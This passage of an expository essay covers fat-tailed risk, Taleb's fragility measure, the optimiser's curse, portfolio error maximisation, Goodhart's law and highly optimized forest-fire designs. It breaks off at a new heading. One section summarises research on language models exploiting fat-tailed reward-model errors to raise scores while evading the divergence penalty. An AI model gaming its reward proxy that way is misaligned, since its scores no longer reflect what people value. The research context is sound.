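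The trading firm's fragility depends on where the bend is. Suppose that once the market has cost it $2 million in a day, the firm has to sell at bad prices, and each further dollar of market loss costs it $3. At the threshold of a $3 million market loss, its fragility rises from 0.11 to 0.16. If the tripling starts at $500,000 instead, the firm loses much more money, but its fragility falls very slightly. Its ordinary losses have grown along with its extreme ones, so its managers can see the problem in everyday results.

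This comparison measures the firm's tail loss against the firm's own spread, as the theorem does. If the loss is measured against the market's spread instead, fragility rises in both cases, to 0.20 when the tripling starts at $2 million and to 0.30 when it starts at $0.5 million. A fragility figure is therefore ambiguous unless it is reported with the spread used to calculate it.

### How doubt about the spread thickens a tail

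Suppose the firm's best estimate of its standard deviation is 1, but the true value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The chance of a large deviation is then the average of the chances under those two values.

| Level | Chance of exceeding it if the standard deviation is 1 | Chance if it is 0.5 or 1.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 13.8% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.1% | 8 |
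| 4 | 0.003% | 0.19% | 60 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 63,000 | 16,000 |

Jensen's inequality explains the result. The chance of exceeding 4 is almost zero when the standard deviation is 0.5, 0.003 per cent when it is 1, and 0.38 per cent when it is 1.5. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 therefore adds far more to the chance than lowering it to 0.5 takes away. Part of the effect comes from the mixture's wider overall spread, with a standard deviation of 1.12, but the mixture still exceeds 4 about 11 times as often as a normal variable with the same standard deviation.

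A mixture of two normal distributions does not have a fat tail in the strict sense, because far enough out its tail falls as fast as that of the wider one. Taleb and Douady point out that more elaborate mixing can produce a power law. One example is the Student t distribution, which results from a normal variable whose standard deviation varies with no upper limit, with very high values possible but rare. Uncertainty about the standard deviation can turn a thin-tailed model into a fat-tailed one, much as uncertainty about the growth rate did for epidemic deaths. A planner who uses only the best estimate of the standard deviation ignores this uncertainty. More data will reduce the uncertainty if the true standard deviation is constant, but not if it keeps changing.

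### Fragile, robust and antifragile

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Antifragile* explains Taleb's three categories with a glass, a rock and the Hydra. Disturbance harms the glass and barely affects the rock, while the Hydra of Greek myth grows more heads the more a hero attacks it. In Taleb and Douady's classification, a fragile thing has a fat tail of losses, whatever its gains. A robust thing has thin tails of both losses and gains, and an *antifragile* thing has a thin tail of losses and a fatter tail of gains.

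Formally, something is robust beyond a threshold if its fragility stays below a chosen limit at that threshold and at every more severe one. Taleb and Douady give the example of an investor who keeps 80 per cent of a portfolio in safe assets. Whatever happens to the other 20 per cent, the portfolio cannot fall below 80 per cent of its starting value. Antifragility requires both robustness against losses and gains that grow with the spread of the shocks, so describing it takes at least two numbers.

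An option can gain from larger price swings. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, oil costs $10 and an investor pays $1 for the right to buy it at that price next year. If the price is then equally likely to be $8 or $12, the option pays $1 on average, so the investor breaks even. If the price is equally likely to be $5 or $15, the option pays $2.50 on average, for a profit of $1.50. The investor can't lose more than $1 in either case. The option is therefore antifragile with respect to the oil price, though whether it is a good purchase depends on what the seller charges.

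### Can planners do without probabilities?

In *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, a letter replying to Michael Shermer's 2012 review of *Antifragile* in *Nature*, Taleb wrote that people can measure an item's fragility without its history or statistics. They only need to judge whether harm accelerates as the shock grows. Taleb and Douady compare the method to measuring a child with an inaccurate ruler, which won't give the right height but can still show that the child is growing.

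In his letter, Taleb calls the relation between acceleration and sensitivity to disorder mathematical rather than empirical. That is correct, but whether harm accelerates in a particular system is an empirical question. Taleb makes this distinction about fasting in his 2018 paper. He does not assert that the body's response to food is convex or that intermittent fasting is beneficial, only that one implies the other. He adds that the analysis cannot apply to a response that nobody can quantify.

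The method also still needs a model of how harm depends on the shock. The deficits of 75 and 550 billion come from such a model, and if it is wrong at 10 per cent unemployment, the correction is wrong too. A levee is harder to assess, because damage behind it stays at zero until water comes over the top. An engineer who considers only floods below that height will find no fragility. Harm also stops accelerating at some point, since deeper water adds little once a flood has destroyed a town.

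Even so, how a system responds to a shock is often easier to study than how likely the shock is. An engineer can load a beam until it breaks or calculate where water would go if a levee failed, but cannot observe a thousand years of floods. This is the strongest practical reason for Taleb's shift from forecasting shocks to assessing exposure to them. The advantage is smaller for economies and financial markets, where nobody can run such tests and people change their behaviour during a crisis.

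Taleb and Douady also acknowledge that their method can reveal the effect of treating a variable as fixed when it varies, but cannot detect a variable that is missing from the model. Their example is a model of option prices that leaves out *credit risk*, the chance that the other party will not pay. Varying the oil price in such a model cannot reveal this risk, because in the model the seller always pays.

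Taleb and Douady say that the measure is usually a fair guide even under the wrong distribution, if at least one of three assumptions holds. One is that the true distribution is wider than the assumed one at every percentile, or narrower at every percentile. Normal and Student t variables with equal standard deviations do not satisfy it, since the Student t is narrower near the centre and wider in the tails. A user worried about mistaking a Student t for a normal must therefore rely on one of the other two assumptions, which concern the shape of the distributions and how steadily fragility changes with the spread.

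Knowing that a system is fragile is also not enough to decide how much to spend on protection. Harm may rise more and more steeply with the size of an asteroid, but a town would still want to know how often asteroids hit before it paid for a shelter. Taleb and Douady's definition of fragility includes a probability distribution, and the figure of 0.11 for the trading firm depends on the normal curve. Without probabilities, planners can still work out whether greater uncertainty increases or reduces the harm, and sometimes which of two designs it harms more.

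Taleb and Douady go further in their 2012 paper, writing that their practical test, which looks for acceleration by varying a model's inputs, "outperforms all other commonly used measures of risk", including expected shortfall and stress tests. They dismiss value at risk as totally ineffective. They do not compare how well the methods predicted losses across a set of banks or portfolios, so their claim of superior performance is an assertion. *Quantitative Finance* published the paper as Taleb and Douady (2013). The more restrained abstract of a 2014 version describes the test as an improvement on stress testing that avoids the flaws of value at risk. The mathematics better supports this claim, because a single stress test shows the loss at one point, not how fast it is growing.

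### The dispute over antifragility

Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, conclude that "antifragility does not exist". They accept that a strategy can gain from a particular kind of shock, but argue that it is always vulnerable to others. Their main example is the *put option*, the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. It gains value when the asset's price falls, but the holder depends on someone taking the other side of the contract and being able to pay.

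In the 1980s many large American investors wanted more protection against falling share prices than banks could sell them. They used *portfolio insurance* instead, a rule for selling shares as prices fell that was meant to imitate a put option. According to Kovalenko and Sornette, more than a third of US institutional investors were using it just before the crash of October 1987. As prices fell, the rule made them all sell at once, which pushed prices down further. In the years before 2008, banks bought protection against losses on mortgage securities from the insurer AIG. The banks treated AIG's default as inconceivable, but AIG had sold so much protection that it could not have paid without a government rescue.

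Both cases involve a variable that the users had left out. Users of portfolio insurance assumed that they could sell without moving the market, and the banks assumed that AIG would pay. Taleb and Douady describe the banks' omission in their example of option prices that leave out credit risk. They also called an insured house robust only on the assumption that the insurer posed no risk. Kovalenko and Sornette are therefore right that no strategy is antifragile against everything, but their examples do not refute a definition limited to one source of shocks and a stated range. Investors who held real put options in 1987, from sellers who could pay, gained from the crash.

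They also object that the systems Taleb praises produce less. Artisans make far fewer goods than modern industry, and hunter-gatherers supported far fewer people than farmers do. They write that Taleb's reasoning, taken to its extreme, would make a beggar's position desirable, since a beggar has nothing to lose. This objection counts against any general advice to prefer antifragile systems, because such advice would have to weigh the lost output against the avoided losses. It does not affect the mathematics, because the definition does not say that antifragile systems are better.

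Taleb and West (2023), in *Working With Convex Responses*, in effect answer the first objection by limiting where antifragility applies. It holds for a single variable over a specific range, and only if losses are also constrained. They apply the idea to cancer treatment, comparing two equal doses of a drug with a larger dose followed by a smaller one. The total dose is the same, so any difference in outcome comes from the shape of the curve that links dose to effect.

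They illustrate this with an S-shaped curve on which a dose of 10 units has half the maximum effect. Two doses of 8 units average 9.7 per cent of the maximum effect, while doses of 9.6 and 6.4 units average 20.5 per cent. Around 12 units the result reverses. Two doses of 12 units average 86 per cent, while doses of 14.4 and 9.6 units average 69 per cent. The changeover comes at about 9.8 units, where the curve switches from bending upwards to bending downwards.

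The curve is an illustration and isn't based on patient data. Taleb and West cite some experimental support, including a study in living organisms in which weekly doses of one type of cancer drug shrank tumours more than daily doses with the same total. They also show that in a tumour with both sensitive and resistant cells, the combined curve can switch several times between bending up and bending down as the dose rises. Doctors would therefore need to measure the response across their planned dose range to tell whether uneven doses would help or harm.

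## How an optimiser picks out the errors in its model

When a doctor tries many dosing schedules on small groups of patients and adopts the one with the best results, that schedule often works less well afterwards, because picking the top result favours lucky schedules as well as good ones. The same thing happens to an *optimiser*, a person or program that scores many designs with a model and picks the one with the best score. A design's score is its true value plus the model's error, so searching for high scores partly selects designs whose value the model overestimates.

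### The optimiser's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option will, on average, get 0.85 less than estimated.

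Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative if each estimate is right on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Disappointment, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one, and for the best one it averages zero.

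The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ. If those values are −1, 0 and 1, and the errors are as before, the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, found a mistake in their simulation and replaced all the figures for options that differ, though the 0.85 for identical options was right.

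Errors that all the options share do less harm. An analyst who overestimates the oil in a field will overrate every plan for developing it, so the forecast will be wrong, but the ranking of the plans may hardly change. Optimisation selects for errors that differ between options, such as leaving out a rare disaster that threatens only some designs.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the estimate is too optimistic, not that the decision is wrong. That is true in the example of three identical options, but the decision can also be worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose an analyst knows that one option is worth exactly 1 and estimates the values of nine worthless options with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the nine estimates exceeds 1 in 79 per cent of cases, so the analyst usually picks a worthless option.

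The bias grows with the number of options, n. For normal errors, it grows roughly like √(2 ln n). For power-law errors with a tail exponent α above 1, it grows like n^(1/α), as the largest observation in a sample does. Some tails lie between these cases and fall like e^(−x^θ), with θ between 0 and 1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bias for these tails grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ).

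The table compares normal errors with errors from a Student t distribution with an alpha of 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and all the options are worth zero.

| Number of options | Average score of the winner, normal errors | Average score of the winner, Student t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 81 |

With three options, the fat-tailed errors cause slightly less disappointment than the normal ones, but with a million they cause more than 16 times as much. These figures assume that the errors are independent. A program that tests a million variants of one bridge makes much the same error about most of them, so its bias will be smaller.

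Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst moves each estimate towards the value that seemed likely before the study, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the analyst should halve every estimate. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities for this calculation. Robust optimisation is one way to avoid choosing a single set of probabilities. It looks for a design that does tolerably well under many plausible models.

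### A design with a hidden tail

A short record may contain no trace of a rare loss. Suppose design A costs 10 a year. Design B costs 9 a year, plus a loss of 1,000 in a disaster that has a 1-in-200 chance each year. The disaster adds 5 a year to B's average cost, bringing it to 14.

A planner compares A and B using 20 years of records. The chance that these years contain no disaster is 0.995^20, or about 90 per cent. In that case B appears to cost 9, and the planner picks it. If the record contains one disaster, B appears to cost 59, and the planner picks A. The estimate of B's cost is unbiased, because it averages 14 over all possible records, but the planner still makes the wrong choice nine times out of ten.

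The problem gets worse when the planner considers more designs. If there is also a design C, with the same costs as B and its own independent risk of disaster, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the two has no disaster in its record. Even a 100-year record has a 61 per cent chance of containing no disaster, and the planner would need about 600 years of records to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

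B would be the better design if its disaster had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance each year. Twenty quiet years cannot settle whether it does, since they have a 98 per cent chance of occurring if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and a 90 per cent chance if it is 1 in 200. The planner needs other evidence, such as an engineer's analysis of how B could fail. Average cost is a reasonable objective here, and the fault lies in the model, which treats the record as complete. (A design chosen with a correct model can also fail badly in extreme conditions, but for other reasons.)

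### Portfolios that maximise error

Researchers have measured the effect most thoroughly in investment. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given variance. His method requires each asset's expected return and variance and the correlations between assets, which investors usually estimate from past prices. Richard Michaud argued in 1989 that the method amounts to "error maximization". It puts the most money into assets with high estimated returns, low estimated variances and low estimated correlations with other assets, and these are the assets whose estimates are most likely to be too favourable.

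Two similar shares show how strong the effect can be. Both have an expected return of 6 per cent a year above the safe interest rate and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.9. The best portfolio holds equal amounts of each and has a Sharpe ratio of 0.31. Suppose an investor instead estimates the two returns at 7 and 5 per cent. The optimiser puts 208 per cent of the investor's money into the first share, raising the extra 108 per cent by selling borrowed shares in the second. The investor expects a Sharpe ratio of 0.38 but gets 0.25. An error of one percentage point is small compared with the standard error of an average return estimated from ten years of data, which is about six points.

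In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 ways of optimising a portfolio with the rule of putting the same amount into every asset. None of the 14 did consistently better than equal weights across seven datasets. They also calculated that, for 25 assets with figures typical of the US stock market, the basic Markowitz method would need about 3,000 months, or 250 years, of data to beat equal weights. The calculation assumed normally distributed returns, so this result does not depend on fat tails.

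Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington (2010) defended optimisation, arguing that the test was unfair because it estimated expected returns from only the previous five or ten years. They found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights when based on longer records, or even on simple but plausible guesses about returns. Ming Yuan and Guofu Zhou (2022) explained why equal weights are hard to beat. When a single factor, such as the overall market, drives all returns and the remaining risks can be spread across many assets, equal weighting approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows. They found that combining equal weights with an optimised portfolio could still do better when there are few assets.

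Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the 2009 experiment on six datasets that run to 2023. One covers ten US industries and the market as a whole. On that dataset, an investor who re-estimated the basic Markowitz portfolio every month from the previous ten years of data would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.06 after trading costs, compared with 0.22 for equal weights. The best fixed portfolio, chosen with hindsight, would have reached 0.55. The Markowitz investor's monthly trades averaged 154 times the value of the portfolio, compared with about 2 per cent for equal weights.

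No strategy beat equal weights on every dataset and measure, but individual wins were more common than before. Leaving out one strategy that was not in the original study, Gelmini and Uberti found 19 statistically significant wins by Sharpe ratio out of 72 comparisons, compared with 5 in 2009. Chance alone would produce about 7 wins if all the strategies were equally good. They also counted wins by *certainty equivalent*, the safe return an investor would accept in place of the risky one, and found 12, compared with 2 in 2009. They attribute the change mainly to more volatile markets.

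Their results partly support Kritzman and his co-authors. When the investor used all the data available at each date instead of only the last ten years, the Markowitz portfolio's Sharpe ratio on the industry data rose from 0.06 to 0.39, well above that of equal weights. On data for S&P 500 sectors, it stayed below equal weights, at 0.12 against 0.22. Optimisation can therefore beat equal weights when the estimates are good enough, but an investor can't tell from the optimiser's forecast whether they are.

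### Risks just beyond the limit

A value-at-risk limit can encourage people to risk losses just beyond its cut-off, even when the model is correct. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012) give an example in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. Suppose a regulator makes banks hold capital against their value at risk at 5 per cent. A trade that loses heavily in an event with a 4 per cent chance may escape the regulator's notice, so traders have a reason to make it.

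Suppose such a trade gains $1 million in 96 years out of 100 and loses $50 million in the other four. It loses about $1 million a year on average. Its 5 per cent value at risk shows no loss, because only 4 per cent of years are bad. Its expected shortfall is about $40 million.

The limit also penalises a trader who spreads the risk. If the trader splits the position into two independent trades of half the size, the chance that at least one of them fails is 7.8 per cent. This is above the cut-off, so value at risk jumps to $24.5 million, although the chance of losing the full $50 million drops from 4 per cent to 0.16 per cent. Someone who optimises returns under this limit will therefore prefer one large bet.

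Pay can add to the temptation. Taleb and colleagues note that traders earn large bonuses when risky trades succeed but do not have to repay an equivalent amount when the trades fail. The trade in the example has a two-in-three chance of going ten years without a loss. The 4 per cent event is an illustration, though, and the paper has no data on how often traders exploit the cut-off in this way.

A limit on expected shortfall would block this trade if the model gave the event its true 4 per cent chance, but it too would allow the trade if the model left the event out.

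### When the error has the fatter tail

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem in the training of AI language models, but one of its theorems applies to any proxy whose error has a fat tail.

Let V be an option's true value, X the error and U = V + X the proxy score. The optimiser accepts only options that score at least t. As t rises without limit, the average true value of the accepted options approaches the average of all options, as if the optimiser had picked at random. The theorem has four conditions:

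- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, as every power law is.
- V has a much thinner tail than X. For some p greater than 1, the ratio t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must go to zero as t grows. If both tails are power laws, V's alpha must exceed X's by more than 1.

Under these conditions a very high score almost always comes from a very large error, and a good option is only a little more likely than a bad one to reach it. To score 20, an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 19, and an option worth 0 needs at least 20. The option worth 1 is only 17 per cent more likely to score 20 if the errors follow the Student t distribution from the earlier table, but about 300 million times more likely if they are normal.

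The next table shows the effect when true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in both columns.

| Lowest score accepted | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, Student t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.53 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10.05 | 0.15 |

Moderate selection works even with the fat-tailed errors. A minimum score of 2.5 admits about 3 per cent of options, and their average true value is 1.40. A minimum of 10 admits only 1 option in 4,500, and most of the gain disappears. The Bayesian remedy for the optimiser's curse also depends on the tail of the error distribution. If an option scores 20, an analyst who assumes normal errors will estimate its true value as 10, but the correct estimate under the Student t distribution is about 0.2.

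In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found the same rise and fall when the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. In their example, the proxy's correlation with the true value is above 0.9999 across all options, yet under extreme selection the average true value falls back to where it started. A high correlation in ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will work at the extremes. But if the true value has a fatter power-law tail than the error, the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

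They also suggest a rough limit on how selective to be, which is the top 14 per cent when the proxy's correlation with the true value is 0.99. The limit is too cautious in some cases. The proxy in the table has a correlation of only 0.71, so their formula would rule out any selection, but accepting only the top 3 per cent clearly helps.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence is the condition least likely to hold in practice. In their example, the errors have thin tails and average zero at every true value, but only options worth between −1 and 1 have large errors. Harder selection then stops raising the true value of the selected options. They give the limit of this value as 0, but direct calculation gives 1, because the best options in that range need slightly smaller errors to be selected.

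When errors depend on true values, selection can also be harmful instead of merely useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which worse options have fatter-tailed errors. The errors average zero and have the same variance for every option, yet the average true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets harder. In an example in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), low true values tend to come with large errors, and hard selection drives the true value to its minimum. The true value falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest. These examples are constructed, but design B has the same pattern, because the feature that makes it cheap in ordinary years also exposes it to the disaster.

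The evidence from AI is mixed. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate its answers. To limit the effect of errors in the scores, they add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that the usual penalty can fail when scores are fat-tailed, because a model can raise its average score without limit by very occasionally producing an answer with an enormous score, while incurring almost no penalty. But when they tested two reward models, the scores mostly looked thin-tailed. Earlier experiments had found that too much training on such scores makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the errors in the scores are not independent of the answers' true value.

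Zhang and colleagues proved that a different penalty, which gives more weight to large increases in any one answer's probability, keeps the average score within a limit. Their proof covers tails that fall like e^(−x^θ) but not power laws. In one set of experiments they made the scores fat-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, because common reward models appear to have thin tails on ordinary prompts.

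## Designs tuned to the expected hazard

A designer who knows the exact chance of every hazard can still produce an optimised system with a dangerous weak spot. Protection takes money or space, so the designer puts most of it where hazards are likely and little where they are rare. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle named the result *highly optimized tolerance*. Such a system copes very well with the disturbances its designer expected but is highly sensitive to unexpected ones and to small flaws in its construction.

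### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates the idea with a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each site is either empty or holds a tree. A single spark lands on the grid. Nothing burns if it hits an empty site, but if it hits a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it has burned every connected tree. The forester wants to maximise the *yield*, the average share of the grid that still holds trees after the spark.

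If the forester plants at random, planting more trees raises the yield at first. But when trees cover about 59 per cent of a large grid, connected trees begin to stretch from one side to the other, and a single spark can burn much of the forest. Beyond that density, planting more trees lowers the yield.

Carlson and Doyle then used a map in which sparks were most likely to land in one corner, with the chance falling away from it like the tail of a normal distribution. A program started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always at the site that gave the best expected yield. This method reached yields above 0.9. The trees formed compact patches separated by lines of empty sites, which acted as firebreaks. Patches were small near the dangerous corner and large far from it. The average fire was much smaller than in a random forest at its best density, even though the random forest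 had fewer trees to burn.

### Why rare places get large patches

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives the best patch sizes. The forest has a total area of 1. Let *p* be the probability per unit area that the spark lands at a given place, *s* the area of the patch there, and *a* the amount of trees lost per unit length of firebreak. For square patches, the calculation has three steps.

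1. A spark burns a whole patch, so each unit of area adds p × s to the expected fire loss.
2. A square patch has a perimeter of 4√s but shares every side with a neighbour, so it needs 2√s of firebreak. Dividing by the patch's area gives 2/√s of firebreak per unit of area, at a cost of 2a/√s.
3. Larger patches raise the first cost and lower the second. The total, ps + 2a/√s, is lowest when its derivative, p − a/s^(3/2), is zero. The best patch size is therefore s = (a/p)^(2/3).

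If sparks are 1,000 times less likely in one place than in another, the best patch there is 100 times as large, with a tenth as much firebreak per unit of area. The expected fire loss per unit of area is also a tenth as high, so on average the forester is right to protect that place less. But a fire that starts there burns 100 times as much forest.

The same formula gives the distribution of fire sizes. Suppose the sparks follow a two-dimensional normal distribution around a central point, with standard deviation σ in each direction. The density of sparks at a distance R from the centre is then proportional to e^(−R²/2σ²), and so is the chance that a spark lands beyond R. The chance that a spark lands where the density is below q is therefore proportional to q. From step 3, a fire is larger than s when it starts where the density is below a/s^(3/2). So the chance of a fire larger than s is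 proportional to s^(−3/2), which is a power law with an alpha of 1.5.

Fire sizes have a fat-tailed distribution even though the distribution of sparks is thin-tailed. Sparks become rarer extremely fast with distance from the centre, but the patches they land in grow almost as fast. Each fourfold increase in fire size cuts the frequency only by a factor of eight, up to a limit set by the edge of the forest. Newman and colleagues found the same rate of decline in simulations on a 128 by 128 grid.

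The result holds for many spark distributions but not all. The review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) lists normal, exponential and power-law distributions among those that lead to fat-tailed fire sizes. Sparks that fall evenly over the forest do not produce fat tails, because the best patches are then all the same size. Sparks that can land only in one small area do not produce them either.

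### When the sparks move or a firebreak has a gap

A forest tuned to one pattern of sparks can do badly under another. Carlson and Doyle report that if sparks fall evenly over a forest tuned to a normal distribution of sparks, the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size. This happens because each patch now catches sparks in proportion to its area, and the large patches have few firebreaks inside them. By contrast, fire sizes in a random forest do not depend on where the sparks land.

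A small flaw can also do great harm. If one tree grows in a firebreak, fire can pass through to the next patch. The damage is worst where a small patch in the dangerous corner borders a much larger one, because sparks are common there and can start a fire that spreads to the larger patch. In a random forest, one more tree makes little difference to the distribution of fire sizes. Carlson and Doyle add that a forester can guard against gaps in the firebreaks, or against several sparks at once, by accepting a somewhat lower yield.

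Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in the internet, which copes with changes in traffic and the loss of a router but is very sensitive to software bugs. These comparisons are analogies rather than tests, and Carlson and Doyle stress that the forest model does not realistically represent any specific system.

### Two zones and one budget

In *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, Doyle and Carlson (2000) extended the argument to any limited supply of protection. A simple case has two zones and one hazard a year, which strikes zone A with probability 0.99 and zone B with probability 0.01. The loss in the struck zone is 1 divided by that zone's share of the protection, so it is 2 if the zone has half the protection.

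In a zone with a share r of the protection and a probability p of being hit, a little extra protection reduces the expected loss at a rate of p/r². At the best split this rate is the same in both zones, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving protection from one to the other. The shares are therefore proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, a ratio of 0.995 to 0.1, so zone A gets 90.9 per cent of the protection and zone B 9.1 per cent. The expected loss is 1.20, compared with 2.00 for an equal split.

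Zone B gets about nine times as much protection as it would if protection were allocated in proportion to its 1 per cent chance. Even so, when the rare hazard strikes, the loss is 10.9 under the tuned design, compared with 2 under the equal split.

If the rare hazard is really ten times as likely, with a probability of 0.10, the tuned design's expected loss rises to 2.09. The equal split's expected loss stays at 2.00, because it loses the same amount wherever the hazard strikes. The tuned design is better as long as the rare hazard's probability is below 9.1 per cent, so a planner can underestimate that probability by a factor of nine and still do no worse than with an equal split. The equal split protects against larger errors, but its expected loss is much higher than the tuned design's when the original estimate is right.

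A fairer comparison is with the best design for the true probability. If that probability is 0.10, the best split gives zone B a quarter of the protection and results in a loss of 1.60, so the planner who assumed 0.01 loses 0.49 more than necessary. A planner who assumes 0.10 when the truth is 0.01 loses 1.36 instead of 1.20, which is 0.16 more than necessary. Underestimating the rare hazard tenfold therefore adds about three times as much loss as overestimating it tenfold. Doyle and Carlson note more generally that errors in small probabilities are especially dangerous, because the places concerned have so little protection.

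### A wrong model or a wrong objective

The loss of 10.9 occurs even if the probability of 0.01 is exactly right. Newman and colleagues criticised the tuned forest on similar grounds. Very large fires happen in that forest even with a correct map of the sparks and perfect firebreaks, because one fire that burns 100 hectares reduces the yield no more than 100 fires that burn one hectare each. They compared the forester to a gambler who maximises expected winnings and is certain to be ruined in the end.

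Whether it is a mistake to optimise only for the average depends on who bears the loss. A company with thousands of forests that burn independently could reasonably do so, but the average is the wrong objective for a village that lives off a single forest.

Newman and colleagues replaced the yield with a score that penalises large losses more heavily. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, the score is (1 − s)^c/c. When c is 1, maximising the average score is the same as minimising the average loss. Lower values of c make the forester more averse to risk, and when c is negative, losing the whole forest gives a score of minus infinity.

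The new objective cut off the tail of the power law and eliminated total losses. On the 128 by 128 grid with normally distributed sparks, the mean yield was 0.904 for the original objective, 0.900 when c was −3 and 0.888 when c was −5. Even when c was −5, the yield fell by less than 2 per cent, but the share of the grid without trees after the spark rose by about a sixth, from 9.6 to 11.2 per cent.

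They warn that protection could require a larger sacrifice in other models, for example where firebreaks cost more. Manning, Carlson and Doyle explain in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that protection takes up unusually little land on the grid. A firebreak across a grid of N by N sites occupies only 1/N of the area, so on a very large grid a forester could prevent almost all fire losses while giving up almost no land. Real firebreaks are expensive to cut and maintain.

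The two-zone example can show both faults. A risk-averse planner might minimise the average squared loss instead of the average loss, which makes the shares proportional to the cube roots of the probabilities.

| Design | Zone B's share of protection | Loss when the rare hazard strikes | Expected loss if its probability is 0.01 | Expected loss if its probability is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss, assuming 0.01 | 9% | 10.9 | 1.20 | 2.09 |
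| Lowest average squared loss, assuming 0.01 | 18% | 5.6 | 1.26 | 1.66 |
| Lowest average loss, assuming 0.10 | 25% | 4.0 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Equal split | 50% | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A planner who uses the first design when the true probability is 0.10 has the wrong model, and better information about the hazard would lead to a better design. A planner who uses it knowing that the probability is 0.01, but for whom a loss of 10.9 would be ruinous, has the wrong objective, which better information would not correct. The disaster looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an investigator has to ask whether the planner would have chosen the same design after learning the true probability.

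Risk aversion can partly make up for a wrong probability. When the true probability is 0.10, the risk-averse design in the second row assumes the wrong value, yet its cost of 1.66 is close to the best possible 1.60. Newman and colleagues similarly conjecture that a risk-averse forest would suffer less from gaps in firebreaks and from changes in the sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. But risk aversion cannot help if the planner gives the rare hazard a probability of zero, because both objectives then leave zone B with no protection.

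### How the forest model compares with real fires

Newman and colleagues cite measurements of real forest fires with an alpha of about 0.5, below the predicted 1.5. At 0.5, quadrupling the burned area only halves the frequency, so very large fires are far more common, relative to small ones, than the model predicts.

Doyle and Carlson's version of the model gives an alpha of 0.5, which closely fits the sizes of 4,284 fires on land managed by the US Fish and Wildlife Service between 1986 and 1995. Manning and colleagues trace the disagreement with the calculation by Newman and colleagues to the number of firebreaks. The calculation holds where firebreaks are dense and patch sizes change almost smoothly from place to place. Where firebreaks are sparse, patch sizes jump, and the tail can be fatter. They demonstrated both patterns in a one-dimensional forest, where alpha is 2 for small fires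 and 1 for large ones. They also suggest that fire records mix many separately optimised systems, which would help the model match real data. This explanation is plausible, but the fire records are not a direct test of it.

Deliberate design may have little to do with the slope of the fire-size distribution. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that historical fires in places without human intervention show much the same slope as recent ones, and a forest of randomly placed trees at its critical density also produces a power law. The exact form of the tail is uncertain too. *Spatial and temporal pattern of wildfires in California from 2000 to 2019* fitted five different curves to the state's fire sizes, including the Pareto and the lognormal, and all five captured the main shape.

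A fat tail in a record of disasters is therefore not evidence that someone optimised the system. But the argument about misplaced protection doesn't depend on a power law, as the two zones show.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin for error

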